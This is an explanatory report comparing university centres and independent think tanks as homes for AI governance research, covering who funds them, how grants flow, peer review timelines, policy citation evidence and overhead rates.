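# University centres and independent think tanks as homes for AI governance research

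## What are the two kinds of home, and who funds them?

AI governance is the set of rules, institutions and habits by which governments and companies steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Political scientists, lawyers, economists and computer scientists study what those rules should be and how to enforce them. For example, they study how a regulator might check a developer's safety claims, or how two rival states might verify an agreement to limit AI systems. Some of these researchers work in government or at AI companies. Many of the others depend on philanthropic grants, and a philanthropist who wants more of this research must decide what kind of organisation should employ the researchers.

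Most of the early groups started in universities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, according to 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began inside FHI in 2018 under Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford. Its predecessors were a 2016 Yale research group and a 2017 Oxford programme. GovAI left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI and the AI industry, also started in a university, New York University, in 2017 and has operated independently since mid-2022. Other groups stayed in their universities, and many newer ones never joined a university.

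### Four tests

University centres and independent think tanks can be told apart by who employs the staff, who holds the money, who can close the unit, and who has to approve a hire or a grant. Their names are little help, since both kinds use "institute" and "centre".

A university centre is a research unit that is legally part of a university. It can't sign an employment contract or open a bank account, so the university does both, and can also close the centre. The centre's host is the larger institution, in practice often a single faculty, that legally employs its staff and holds its funds. Even a director who has found a good candidate and the money to pay her needs the host's consent to hire. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's own account of its end, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and later declined to renew the remaining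 contracts, and the institute closed in April 2024.

An independent think tank is a policy research organisation with its own legal identity and board. It employs its own staff and holds its own money. Its director can usually hire someone or accept a grant without outside approval, and only its board can decide to close it. GovAI's board, for example, has members from academia, philanthropy and policy.

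A university-based think tank is a unit inside a university that writes mainly for policymakers. The standard example is Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (Muehlhauser 2019), which announced CSET's launch on behalf of its main early funder, calls it simply a think tank. It is also organised like one, with about 50 people and separate teams for analysis, data, operations and external affairs. On the four tests, though, CSET matches a university centre, because Georgetown employs its staff, holds its accounts and can close it. There are therefore two kinds of home in law, and a university-based think tank is a type of university centre. It is harder to say whether this arrangement gives a funder the advantages of both.

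Some organisations have more layers than this. Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, for example, is part of the university and itself contains the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) as well as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Think tanks can be layered too. RAND is a large American think tank with its own board, and its Technology and Security Policy Center does much of its work on AI. A researcher there who wants to hire someone has to meet RAND's requirements, much as a researcher at CSET has to meet Georgetown's. So even when a think tank is independent, the team a grant is meant for may not be.

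The tests also leave out the power of a funder who supplies most of a unit's budget. At both university centres and independent think tanks, such a funder can end the unit by declining to renew its funding, whatever the statutes provide.

### How a grant reaches each home

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI governance research. The money for its grants comes mostly from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving's staff find or receive a proposal, investigate it and recommend a sum. If the recipient is an independent think tank, few steps remain. The think tank signs a grant agreement and receives the money, and its director spends it and reports back.

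A grant to a university centre is an agreement with the university, whose research office checks the terms and signs. A finance office then opens a project account, and the centre's director spends from it under the university's rules on pay, purchasing and travel. The university normally also asks for a contribution to indirect costs, which are its shared spending on buildings, finance, legal and personnel services. CSET receives its money through Georgetown in this way.

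Some funders support university research partly through outside organisations. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* lists, among related grants, a gift of $775,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for the InterACT Laboratory, a research group under the computer scientist Anca Dragan. It also lists a grant of $59,400 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit outside the university, to support the same laboratory. Such a nonprofit can buy equipment or pay for help without going through university procedures. Most of the money still went to the university, which suggests that this route has limits.

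The host's procedures matter more now that the funder approves grants so quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes how a $10m grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman establish an institute was approved 12 days after the first conversation. A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator. If a university then takes two months to complete the contract, it causes most of the wait.

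A general support grant can be spent on anything within the recipient's mission, while a restricted grant pays only for a named project or purpose. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank working on AI standards, computing power and international governance, received $11.5m over two years "for general support", according to Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2025). Two months earlier, GovAI received $441,613 for a named but broad purpose, "AI governance field-building", which Good Ventures' *GovAI* (2025) describes as research plus a pipeline of new talent.

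Many organisations hold both types at once. Epoch AI's *Funders*, the donor list of a nonprofit that gathers data on AI progress, shows $22.7m of general support from Coefficient in October 2026, along with $2.74m for a public tracker of data centres and $600,000 for computing. (The October sum is almost exactly a third of a $68m, three-year renewal that Coefficient had announced the month before, so it is presumably the first instalment.)

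The difference between general support and restricted grants matters most when research priorities change partway through a grant. Suppose a think tank has planned a year of work on export controls and a legislature suddenly takes up a bill on AI audits. With general support, the director can move three people to the bill right away, but with a restricted grant she has to write to the funder first or use other funding for the new work. General support also covers expenses that project budgets don't fully cover, such as an accountant or the two months between grants. AI Now reports that its funding generally comes without earmarks for specific projects and presents this as a protection for its findings.

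Some grants fall between restricted and general support because the funder relies on a particular person to decide how the money is spent. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $6m to spend at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny, who put it into the Technology and Security Policy Center. Open Philanthropy had earlier given $2.5m on the same terms, citing his past record as a reason for confidence. A university centre with general support may choose its topics freely, but the host university still sets its pay scales and hiring rules.

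### Soft money and established posts

Most researchers in these Oxford and Cambridge centres are on soft money, which means their salaries last only as long as outside grants do. They don't hold established posts, which are permanent jobs that the university itself commits to paying for, though people outside universities tend to assume they do.

CFI, for example, launched in October 2016 on a ten-year, £10m grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder, after winning one of four places in an open competition, as Trinity College, Cambridge, announced. Huw Price's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* describes ten projects, each with an academic leader and most with one or more postdoctoral research associates. Price was the centre's academic director and also held Cambridge's Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy, which did not depend on the centre for its existence,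 as a research associate's job on a project normally would.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an active centre, looks similar. In its November 2025 newsletter, AIGI (2025) welcomed two postdoctoral researchers and seven doctoral students. Such posts are designed to last only a few years. The turnover brings in new talent, but much of what the centre has learned leaves with the people who go.

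An independent think tank has no established posts, because it has no larger institution to back them. It can give staff permanent contracts, but these are only about as secure as its reserves and next grant. For the typical junior researcher, job security therefore differs less between the two homes than their reputations suggest. The main difference is for senior scholars, because a university can give them a job for life.

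### Who pays in 2026

Most of the funding for both university centres and independent think tanks comes from Coefficient Giving. It committed $168m in 2024 and $351m in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people). In September 2026 it expected its commitments for the year to pass $1bn, having committed $352m in August.

Coefficient's staff have used that $1bn figure for different things. In the September post, it covers technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. Coefficient Giving's description of the catastrophic risks division gives around $1bn for technical safety, governance, capacity building and biosecurity together. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, wrote of about $1bn in AI grants from Good Ventures alone. None of the three gives a separate figure for governance research.

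The best source for comparing funders is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the grantmaking platform Manifund updated on 1 November. It puts Coefficient's giving at $409m in 2025 and $1bn in 2026. Its rows add up to roughly $566m for all the listed funders in 2025 and $1.85bn in 2026. On these numbers, Coefficient's share was about 72% in 2025 and will be about 54% in 2026.

The apparent fall is uncertain because the 2026 column consists of expectations and counts some money twice, once under the original donor and once under an intermediary. The second-largest entry is $250m from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. By November the foundation had not published a list of grantees for its AI resilience programme, whose stated priorities are biological and cyber defence, model safety, and young people. Excluding the foundation's $250m, Coefficient's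 share is 62%. Moskovitz also funds the field through other channels. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has long distributed money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, recommended $63m in its main 2026 round, and Moskovitz supplied $29m of it.

All these figures cover AI safety as a whole, including technical work. For governance research aimed at catastrophic risks, a reasonable guess is that Coefficient Giving (CG) supplies well over half of the money, but nobody has published the number. Muehlhauser, who runs Coefficient's team for AI governance and international policy, says one reason good organisations still have funding gaps is that they are trying to diversify and "non-CG money is scarcer than CG money". According to Coefficient's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), a separate team under Watney has handled American AI policy since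 July 2026. Applicants can therefore now approach two teams, but both belong to the same funder.

Several smaller funders matter more for governance than their size suggests. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give up to $100m in 2026 across all its causes, and governance is its only named AI programme. The Astralis Foundation, which aims for about $100m, supports governance capacity in Europe and cooperation in Asia. It takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and its grantees include the European team of the Institute for Law & AI. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, has aimed to direct $200m in donations. In September the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50m over three to seven years through a Berlin foundation whose interests include international agreements and their verification.

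Manifund's list leaves out a second group of funders, who care more about labour, rights and corporate accountability than about catastrophe. Ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, formed a coalition called Humanity AI and promised $500m over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* puts the coalition's first grants at just over $18m, and only some of that is for policy research. In Europe, 18 funders have pledged €10m through a pooled fund that had awarded €13.6m since 2020, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. This second group is probably more important to an organisation like AI Now than the funders on Manifund's list.

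The dominance of a few donors has also drawn political criticism. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a manufactured campaign. He relied on the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traces more than $1bn to a small circle that includes Moskovitz and Tallinn. New donors may widen that circle. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. But as Stan (2026) notes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, the field's next wave of money depends on the stock-market listings of AI companies, the same companies that governance researchers study.

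### Twelve organisations

The table sorts a dozen organisations by the four tests. One not yet mentioned is the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), an Oxford centre for philosophers, economists and psychologists that did some work on AI. Another is the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that Watney co-founded and that covers AI among other subjects.

| Organisation | Type | Host | Founded | Status in late 2026 |
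|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | University centre | Oxford, Faculty of Philosophy | 2005 | Closed April 2024 |
| GPI | University centre | Oxford | 2018 | Closed July 2025 |
| CSER | University centre | Cambridge | 2012 | Active |
| CFI | University centre | Cambridge | 2016 | Active |
| CSET | University-based think tank | Georgetown | 2019 | Active |
| GovAI | Independent think tank | None since 2021; before that, Oxford | 2018 | Active |
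| AI Now | Independent think tank | None since 2022; before that, New York University | 2017 | Active |
| RAND | Independent think tank | None | 1948 | Active |
| Institute for Law & AI | Independent think tank | None | 2020 | Active |
| IAPS | Independent think tank | None | 2023 | Active |
| Institute for Progress | Independent think tank | None | 2022 | Active |
| Epoch AI | Independent think tank | None | 2022 | Active |

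This list can't provide a reliable survival rate. The two organisations that closed were both university centres, but both were at Oxford, and most of the think tanks are too young to have faced a serious test. Small think tanks that fail also tend to close without anyone writing about them.

### What a funder has to weigh

Six considerations affect the choice of home. The first is scholarly credibility, meaning whether other academics, and the officials who rely on them, trust the work. The second is speed, which conflicts with the first because a legislature can settle a question before a journal has found referees for a paper on it. The third is overhead, which determines how much of a grant pays for research. Funders and grantees often disagree about it, because some funders will add no more than 10% to direct costs (the spending that belongs to one project, such as a researcher's salary).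 The fourth is access to policymakers, which includes both getting meetings with officials and staying involved while they draft the text. The fifth is independence from funders, a worry for both homes because there are so few funders. The last is survival, which is at risk if a host turns hostile, a founder leaves, or a founding grant runs out.

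## What does peer review add, and how long does it take?

Peer review is the main reason scholarly credibility conflicts with speed. Experts who had no part in a paper read it and advise an editor whether to publish it. University researchers need peer-reviewed papers to get their next job. Think tank staff can submit to the same journals but have less reason to, because their readers are officials who may want an answer this month. A funder choosing between a university centre and a think tank therefore needs to know what review adds to a governance paper and what is lost by waiting for it.

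Suppose that in November 2026 a researcher finishes a proposal to require developers to get a government licence for any AI model that can complete tasks above a certain length. Half of her paper is a legal argument about which agency could issue the licence. In the other half, she estimates what current models can do and proposes where to set the threshold. She has five ways to publish it.

### Five ways to publish one paper

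At a journal, an editor reads the paper first and may reject it immediately. Otherwise, the editor looks for two or three referees, some of whom decline or reply late. The referees write reports, the editor asks for changes, the author revises, and the referees often read the paper again. After acceptance, the paper still has to go through production. Journals generally forbid authors to submit a paper to more than one journal at a time, so an author whose paper is rejected has to start again at another journal.

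Computer science conferences review papers on a fixed schedule. NeurIPS, one of the largest in machine learning, usually takes submissions in May, announces decisions in September and meets in December. Volunteers review the papers, authors get a short period to reply, and a committee accepts or rejects each paper. Authors don't get a long round of revision to fix serious problems, and they would have to fit any legal argument into about nine pages.

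Most American law reviews belong to law schools, and students edit them. She can submit to dozens at once and use an offer from one to ask a more prestigious one for a faster decision. The students choose papers largely without outside experts, then spend months checking the footnotes against their sources. Few journals check sources so closely. This checking would help the legal half of her paper, but it would help much less with the half about what AI models can do, which law students are poorly placed to judge.

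A preprint is a paper that its author posts online before peer review. The server's moderators check that it is on topic and looks like research, and it usually appears within days. In October 2025 the main preprint server for computer science stopped taking position papers in that subject unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. A governance paper that proposes a licensing scheme might well count as a position paper. Its author could instead post it on SSRN, a server popular with lawyers and economists, or on an employer's website.

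The last option is a think-tank report, for which the rules vary a lot. RAND's *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis*, first issued in 1997 and last revised in 2022, has six headings: engagement, inclusion, relevance, rigor, transparency and legitimacy. RAND applies them at the start of a project, during the work, and to the finished product. A reviewer can therefore object to a method before anyone has spent a year on it, whereas a journal referee normally sees only the finished paper. The standards don't set a number of reviewers or a deadline.

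At CSET, the Georgetown think tank, analysts help coordinate internal reviews and a director of analysis manages a separate external review. Puglisi (2024), a former senior fellow there, told a US House committee that her report had five peer reviewers and a fact check. Other organisations require less review. RTI Press (2024), the publishing arm of a large American research nonprofit, requires at least two reviews, with experts from both inside and outside the organisation, but only one for a policy brief. According to its *Editorial policy*, the Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank, internally reviews everything it publishes and also sends its more substantial papers to outside reviewers.

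When a think tank calls a report "peer reviewed", it may have had one reviewer or five. RAND's technical reports all went through peer review, according to its *Evaluating Grant Peer Review in the Health Sciences*. But between 1993 and 2003 RAND also circulated "unrestricted drafts", which usually had no formal editing or review and which its *Neighborhoods, Poverty and Children's Well-being* compares to academic discussion papers.

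A think tank also normally picks its own reviewers, and by then it has paid for the project and may have promised the result to a funder, whereas a journal editor loses nothing by rejecting the paper.

### Nine to eighteen months

Recent papers about publishing still rely on measurements that are several years old. *Deferred Acceptance Algorithm Improves Peer Review Process* (2026) uses an average of 13 weeks for a journal's first response, which Janine Huisman and Jeroen Smits calculated in 2017. *Tenure Under Pressure* (2025) cites authors' reports on the website SciRev, in which the whole process often takes 12 to 18 months over several rounds, implying four to six months a round.

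Publication times vary by field. Bo-Christer Björk and David Solomon studied 2,700 papers in 2013 and found that the delay from submission to publication averaged about nine months in chemistry and 18 in business and economics. *Do conspicuous manuscripts experience shorter time in the duration of peer review?* (2021) notes that Huisman and Smits also found review faster in the natural sciences than in the humanities and social sciences. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) places mathematics, computer science and economics among the slower fields, and cites an earlier survey in which conservation biologists reported a median turnaround of 14 weeks and thought six would be reasonable. AI governance draws on economics, computer science, law and political science, so its papers will probably take closer to 18 months than nine.

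Researchers can't easily avoid the wait by choosing a quick journal. Most of the variation in time to acceptance that Björk and Solomon found was between papers at the same journal, according to *Which Review Aspect Has a Greater Impact* (2026). The averages also leave out time spent on earlier rejections. If two journals each take 13 weeks to reject the licensing paper, six months pass before it reaches the journal that will publish it.

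How much the time spent in review matters depends on how fast the subject changes. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows roughly tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). If the true doubling time were 10% longer or shorter, it would still grow between eightfold and thirteenfold.

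Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks. Suppose the researcher proposes a licence for models with horizons above 100 hours, so that it covers no public model today. On this trend, the leading public models would pass her threshold in about seven months. In a year they would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

The table applies the same calculation to each route. The times for law reviews and think-tank reports are rough estimates, and the think-tank figure assumes that reviewers get a firm deadline.

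| Route | Who decides | Time from submission or draft to publication | Growth in time horizons meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal | Editor, with outside referees | 9 to 18 months | 6 to 32 times |
| Computer science conference | Committee, with volunteer reviewers | About 7 months | About 4 times |
| US law review | Student editors | About a year | About 10 times |
| Preprint | Moderators, on topic and form only | Days | Almost none |
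| Think-tank report | The think tank, with reviewers it chooses | 1 to 2 months | 1.2 to 1.5 times |

Review is not as bad as these numbers suggest. The researcher can update her estimates when she revises, though she may then have to rethink the threshold too. Her legal argument will last much longer, because the powers of an American agency change less often than every 3.6 months. Most importantly, she can usually post a preprint on the day she submits to a journal, so officials can read the paper then and only the journal's approval comes a year later. That delay matters little to a legislator, though it matters a great deal to a postdoctoral researcher looking for a job.

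### Does review make papers better?

Few studies test what peer review adds. In *The state of evidence*, Overbeke and Wager (2011) surveyed the literature on biomedical journals, where interest in the question has been strongest. They found mostly editorials, commentaries, reviews and letters, and little evidence on what peer review achieves.

The existing studies suggest a modest benefit. In 1994 Steven Goodman and colleagues compared 111 manuscripts before and after review and editing at the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Assessors who didn't know which version they had scored each one on 34 aspects of quality. Scores improved on 33 of them, mostly slightly, though the study can't separate the referees' contribution from the editors'. Some of the largest gains were in how authors discussed limitations and how far they generalised from their results. Governance papers are prone to faults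 in both areas, because authors who want a law passed have a reason to sound certain.

Reviewers are worse at finding mistakes. Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) planted nine major errors in each of several short papers and sent them to about 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*. The average reviewer found fewer than three of the errors in the first paper. More reviewers would help to the extent that they notice different errors. If three reviewers each had an independent one-in-three chance of spotting each error, together they would find about six of the nine. In practice they would find fewer, because reviewers tend to catch the same easy errors and miss the same hard ones.

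Acceptance at a machine learning conference is only weak evidence that a governance paper is good. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, gave 166 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of them, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

All of this evidence comes from medicine and machine learning. A licensing proposal has less room for the kind of errors Schroter planted, and relies more on judgements about which competent referees would disagree. Review probably makes such a paper clearer and more cautious. There is little reason to think that it reliably stops a bad proposal, or that a journal's referees are much better at stopping one than the same number of careful readers at a think tank.

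### When someone wants the finding to be wrong

Even if peer review improves papers only a little, it may protect them from attack. A company that dislikes the licensing proposal will look for an easy way to dismiss it, and pointing out that nobody has reviewed it is about the easiest. Review by referees with no stake in the answer removes that excuse. AI governance particularly needs such referees because critics such as David Sacks already portray the field as a campaign by a few donors, and journal editors don't normally depend on those donors for their salaries.

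Puglisi's case shows how far review can protect a report. While at CSET, she wrote about the Chinese genomics company BGI, which responded with legal threats. She told the House committee in September 2024 that the report met "scathing opposition" within CSET despite the five reviewers and the fact check, and that Georgetown had not given her the support it promised. Dewey Murdick, CSET's director at the time, then said publicly that the organisation stood behind her research and that a careful review had found no evidence against the report's findings, according to *Chinese Companies Use Legal Threats to Halt Foreign Research* (2025), a New York Times article. BGI had not sued her when the article appeared.

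Puglisi and Murdick agreed in public about the findings, and the review plausibly made this easier. But the five reviewers couldn't settle how far an employer should go in defending an author against a company's lawyers, and a journal's referees couldn't have either.

Defenders of think tanks reply that preprints and invited reviewers already provide most of this protection. METR, for example, published the November update to its time horizons on its own website, with sections on methodology and robustness checks and appendices on how the team estimated the difficulty of tasks. The update looks much like a journal article, and METR got serious criticism of its method without going through a journal.

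Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. METR's method assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Fithian dropped that assumption and found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside this range, a straight line fits fairly well.

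Nine days after METR's update, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested a different weakness. METR treats the time humans need for each task as known, although the estimate often rests on few attempts. Allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This instability matters for the licensing paper, which sets its threshold in hours. A good referee would have raised the point, and here an unpaid volunteer raised it within days.

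Relying on volunteers has two problems, however. Most governance papers are less famous than METR's chart, so a report on how local governments buy AI may never attract a reviewer like Fithian. Volunteers also have no power over the author, whereas a journal editor can refuse to publish until the author provides the data. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, a bias that could change the doubling time, and had to ask METR for the data.

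Invited reviewers solve the first problem, since they read the paper whether or not it is famous. But they have no more power than volunteers unless the think tank agrees to be bound by what they say. It could do so fairly easily, by letting an outsider choose the reviewers and publishing their reports alongside the paper. A think tank can also correct the record later. RAND's *Publication Withdrawn* says that RAND may withdraw a product that falls short of its standards, in "exceedingly rare cases", much as a journal retracts an article. These steps would give a think tank most of what a journal offers, but it would still lack an established journal's reputation among academics, and some officials rely on academics to tell them whom to trust.

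### What policy documents cite

If officials strongly preferred journal articles to reports, their references would probably show it. In *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked at 17.5 million documents in Overton, a database that collects policy documents and uses software to detect what they cite. Governments published 85.7% of the documents, intergovernmental organisations 8.0% and think tanks 6.0%.

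The software found no citations in most of the documents. Among government documents, 4.7% cite at least one scholarly work and 7.4% cite at least one other policy document. Subject matter explains part of this gap. Documents about law are among the least likely to cite research, and documents about law or politics tend to cite other policy documents instead. Documents on health, the economy, and science and technology cite research more often, and AI governance belongs to both groups of subjects.

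Overton's "policy documents" include laws, official reports and the publications of other governments, and governments probably cite one another a great deal, so the 7.4% is not a score for think tanks. The software also misses some citations, because it recognises a scholarly work only through a registered identifier, and a policy document only if Overton already holds a copy. Officials can also use a paper without citing it.

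However, the software found 23.7 million references to scholarly works and only 7.8 million to policy documents. Documents that cite any scholarship cite about 18 scholarly works on average, while those that cite other policy documents cite about four. So a small number of research-heavy documents account for most of the scholarly citations. In an earlier study that Murat and colleagues describe, only about 1.1% of 12.3 million papers from 2012 to 2018 had been cited in a policy document.

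Journal articles may reach government partly through think tanks. About 31% of think-tank documents cite scholarly work, more than six times the share of government documents that do. This fits a process in which a scholar publishes an article, a think tank turns it into a report, and an official reads only the report. The data don't track individual ideas, so this remains a guess. If it is right, part of the value of journal articles on AI governance depends on think tanks reading them.

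The data offer little evidence about AI in particular. In *Overton*, Szomszor and Adie (2022) assessed which topics had enough links between policy documents and research to analyse, and gave health, economics, social care and the environment as examples. There are individual cases for AI, such as one reported by CSET (2023). The first annual report of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the US government, cited CSET's research heavily and highlighted its recommendations on immigration, according to CSET. Although the think tank chose its own best example, the case shows that an official body will rely on a think tank's reports when it writes about AI. Surveys can capture what policymakers read but don't cite.

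### The same venues, different incentives

University centres and independent think tanks increasingly publish in the same places. CSET, which legally belongs to a university, records in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that its researchers presented work at a workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025 and at an Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers conference on AI in May. Independent organisations also use academic venues. Anka Reuel of Stanford and Ben Bucknall of GovAI led *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2025), a long survey that appeared in a peer-reviewed machine learning journal. University researchers also post preprints and write policy briefs.

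The type of employer is therefore a poor guide to whether experts have reviewed a given paper, but a better guide to how staff will spend their time. In 2023 CSET, with 63 full-time staff, published more than 50 reports and more than 50 blog posts and commentaries. An analyst there who spends four months answering a journal's referees has less time to write these. Staff at a university centre have more reason to publish in journals, because the host university may judge the centre by its journal record. FHI and its faculty clashed over what counted as good work. Both FHI and GPI closed, though GPI had a stronger record in journals.

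A funder can therefore change how a think tank publishes more easily than how a university centre does. A think tank will probably send its most important findings to referees if a grant pays for the extra months of staff time. It is harder to get quick briefs from a university centre by funding them, because its junior researchers are on short contracts and their next employer will count their journal articles.

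## How much of a grant goes to overhead?

A funder often pays less towards overhead, or indirect costs, at a university than at an independent think tank, because some large foundations limit what universities can charge. The university must cover the rest from other income, which gives it a reason to accept fewer of these grants or to put little staff time into them. A project that looks cheaper at a university can therefore take longer there.

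### How to read an overhead rate

Funders calculate overhead rates on different bases, and many use direct costs. If a university spends $100 directly on a project and charges 10%, the grant comes to $110, so overhead takes 10/110 of it, or 9.1%. In general, a rate of r on direct costs takes r/(1 + r) of the whole grant. The two figures are close at low rates, but a 55% rate takes 35.5% of the grant, though people can easily assume it takes more than half.

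The University of Massachusetts, for example, received $248m in grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. More than $80m of that went to indirect costs, according to *Capped Costs, Increasing Pressures*, a brief from the NEA, an American teachers' union. Overhead therefore took about a third of the grant money, equal to nearly half of what went to direct costs.

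US universities also apply their federal rates to only part of a project's direct costs. They generally leave out equipment, tuition and most of any large subgrant. If these make up $200,000 of $1m in direct costs, a 55% rate produces $440,000 in overhead, an effective rate of 44%.

### What foundations pay

Under Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs*, universities and community colleges can charge at most 10% of direct costs for overhead. A project with $100 of direct costs can therefore request up to $110. A $100 request that includes $10 of overhead exceeds the limit, because $10 is about 11% of the remaining $90 in direct costs.

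The main grantee also can't charge overhead on money it passes to others. Suppose a university receives $1m for direct costs and sends $300,000 of it to a partner. It can charge 10% on the remaining $700,000, which is $70,000. Its staff still have to write the partner's contract and check the partner's spending.

Coefficient publishes no overhead cap for other kinds of recipient. A think tank presumably proposes a rate and justifies it to the grant investigator. The rate matters little for general support grants, such as those IAPS and Epoch AI received.

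The Hewlett Foundation, a large Californian funder, also treats universities and think tanks differently. Its *Policy on Indirect Costs for Project or Program Grants* (2019) sets no fixed overhead rate for US nonprofits, which propose what they think the work really costs. Universities normally get 10% of the total grant, or 11.1% of direct costs. Hewlett will pay more if a university can tie the extra cost to the project, an exception that Coefficient's published policy lacks.

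Hewlett adopted this policy after a survey of its grantees, described in the foundation's *A step toward supporting the true cost of nonprofits' work*. Of those who responded, 34% said their grant had failed to cover all their indirect costs, and 11% said it hadn't even covered the direct costs. Hewlett attributes this to a "starvation cycle", an idea from Ann Goggins Gregory and Don Howard, in which funders expect unrealistically low overhead, nonprofits respond by understating their costs and neglecting their finance and personnel systems, and the low figures then confirm the funders' expectations.

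Hewlett's presumption of 10% overhead for universities is a little odd, because it considers fixed formulas inadequate. Neither foundation explains in its policy why it singles universities out. The most likely reason is that a university already has buildings, lawyers and a finance office, and would pay for them without the grant.

The MacArthur Foundation is more generous. Its *Indirect Cost Policy* normally gives a nonprofit with a project grant an extra 29% of project costs. The figure comes from a study MacArthur commissioned of tax filings from more than 130,000 US nonprofits, which found that 29% was the lowest overhead rate associated with financial health. This suggests that a think tank trying to run on 10% is taking a risk, though it doesn't prove that higher overhead makes a nonprofit healthy, since richer organisations can afford more overhead.

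However, MacArthur's 29% covers less than a university's federal rate does. MacArthur counts a project's share of rent, utilities and depreciation as project costs, and the 29% pays for finance, personnel services, fundraising, insurance and board meetings. MacArthur also excludes some grants from the policy, such as general operating support for a separately managed centre at a large organisation. Many university centres fit that description, so their directors can't count on 29%.

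| Payer and rate | Overhead on $1m of direct costs | Share of the whole grant |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, universities: 10% of direct costs | $100,000 | 9.1% |
| Hewlett, universities: 10% of the total grant | $111,000 | 10% |
| US agencies under the blocked 2025 caps: 15% of direct costs | $150,000 | 13% |
| MacArthur, project grants: 29% of project costs | $290,000 | 22.5% |
| US agencies, university with a 55% rate | $550,000 | 35.5% |

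### The fight over federal rates

Each large American research university negotiates its overhead rate with the federal government, which has used this method since 1965, according to a Senate report quoted by the Congressional Research Service. The facilities part of the rate covers buildings, equipment, maintenance and libraries. The administrative part covers payroll, purchasing, departmental offices and compliance, and the government has capped it at 26% since the 1990s. A university with a 55% rate therefore has a facilities rate of at least 29%. Duke's total rate was 61% in 2025, according to NEA. *White House Proposes Indirect Changes to Indirect Costs* (Zhang, 2026) puts the minimum that any university may use at 15%.

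In February 2025 NIH announced that it would cap universities' overhead rate at 15%. The Department of Energy, the Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation soon announced the same cap. NIH argued that universities readily accept foundation grants with much lower overhead than the government pays. But universities can afford those grants partly because federal ones pay closer to the full cost, which weakens the comparison.

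Courts blocked all four caps, and negotiated rates didn't change in 2025, according to *Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case* (2026) by FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies. On 5 January 2026 a federal appeals court held that NIH's cap violated both a condition Congress had attached to its funding and the health department's own regulations, as APLU's *First Circuit Court of Appeals Upholds Block on NIH Cuts* (2026) reported. The administration didn't appeal to the Supreme Court by the deadline, and it dropped its appeals in the other three cases.

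The administration has kept looking for other ways to reduce overhead payments. Its 2027 budget request included the NIH cap again, but even Republican senators were unenthusiastic, as Roll Call reported in *Senators spurn budget request for NIH overhead cost cap* (2026). The White House budget office then proposed a rule that leaves the negotiated rates alone but tells agencies to prefer applicants with lower ones, "all else being equal". Federal grants would also stop paying for journal subscriptions, and would pay publication fees only if a statute required it or the agency approved them in advance. Three university associations, COGR, AAU and APLU, argue in *OMB Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance* (2026) that these changes would reduce what universities recover even without a formal cap.

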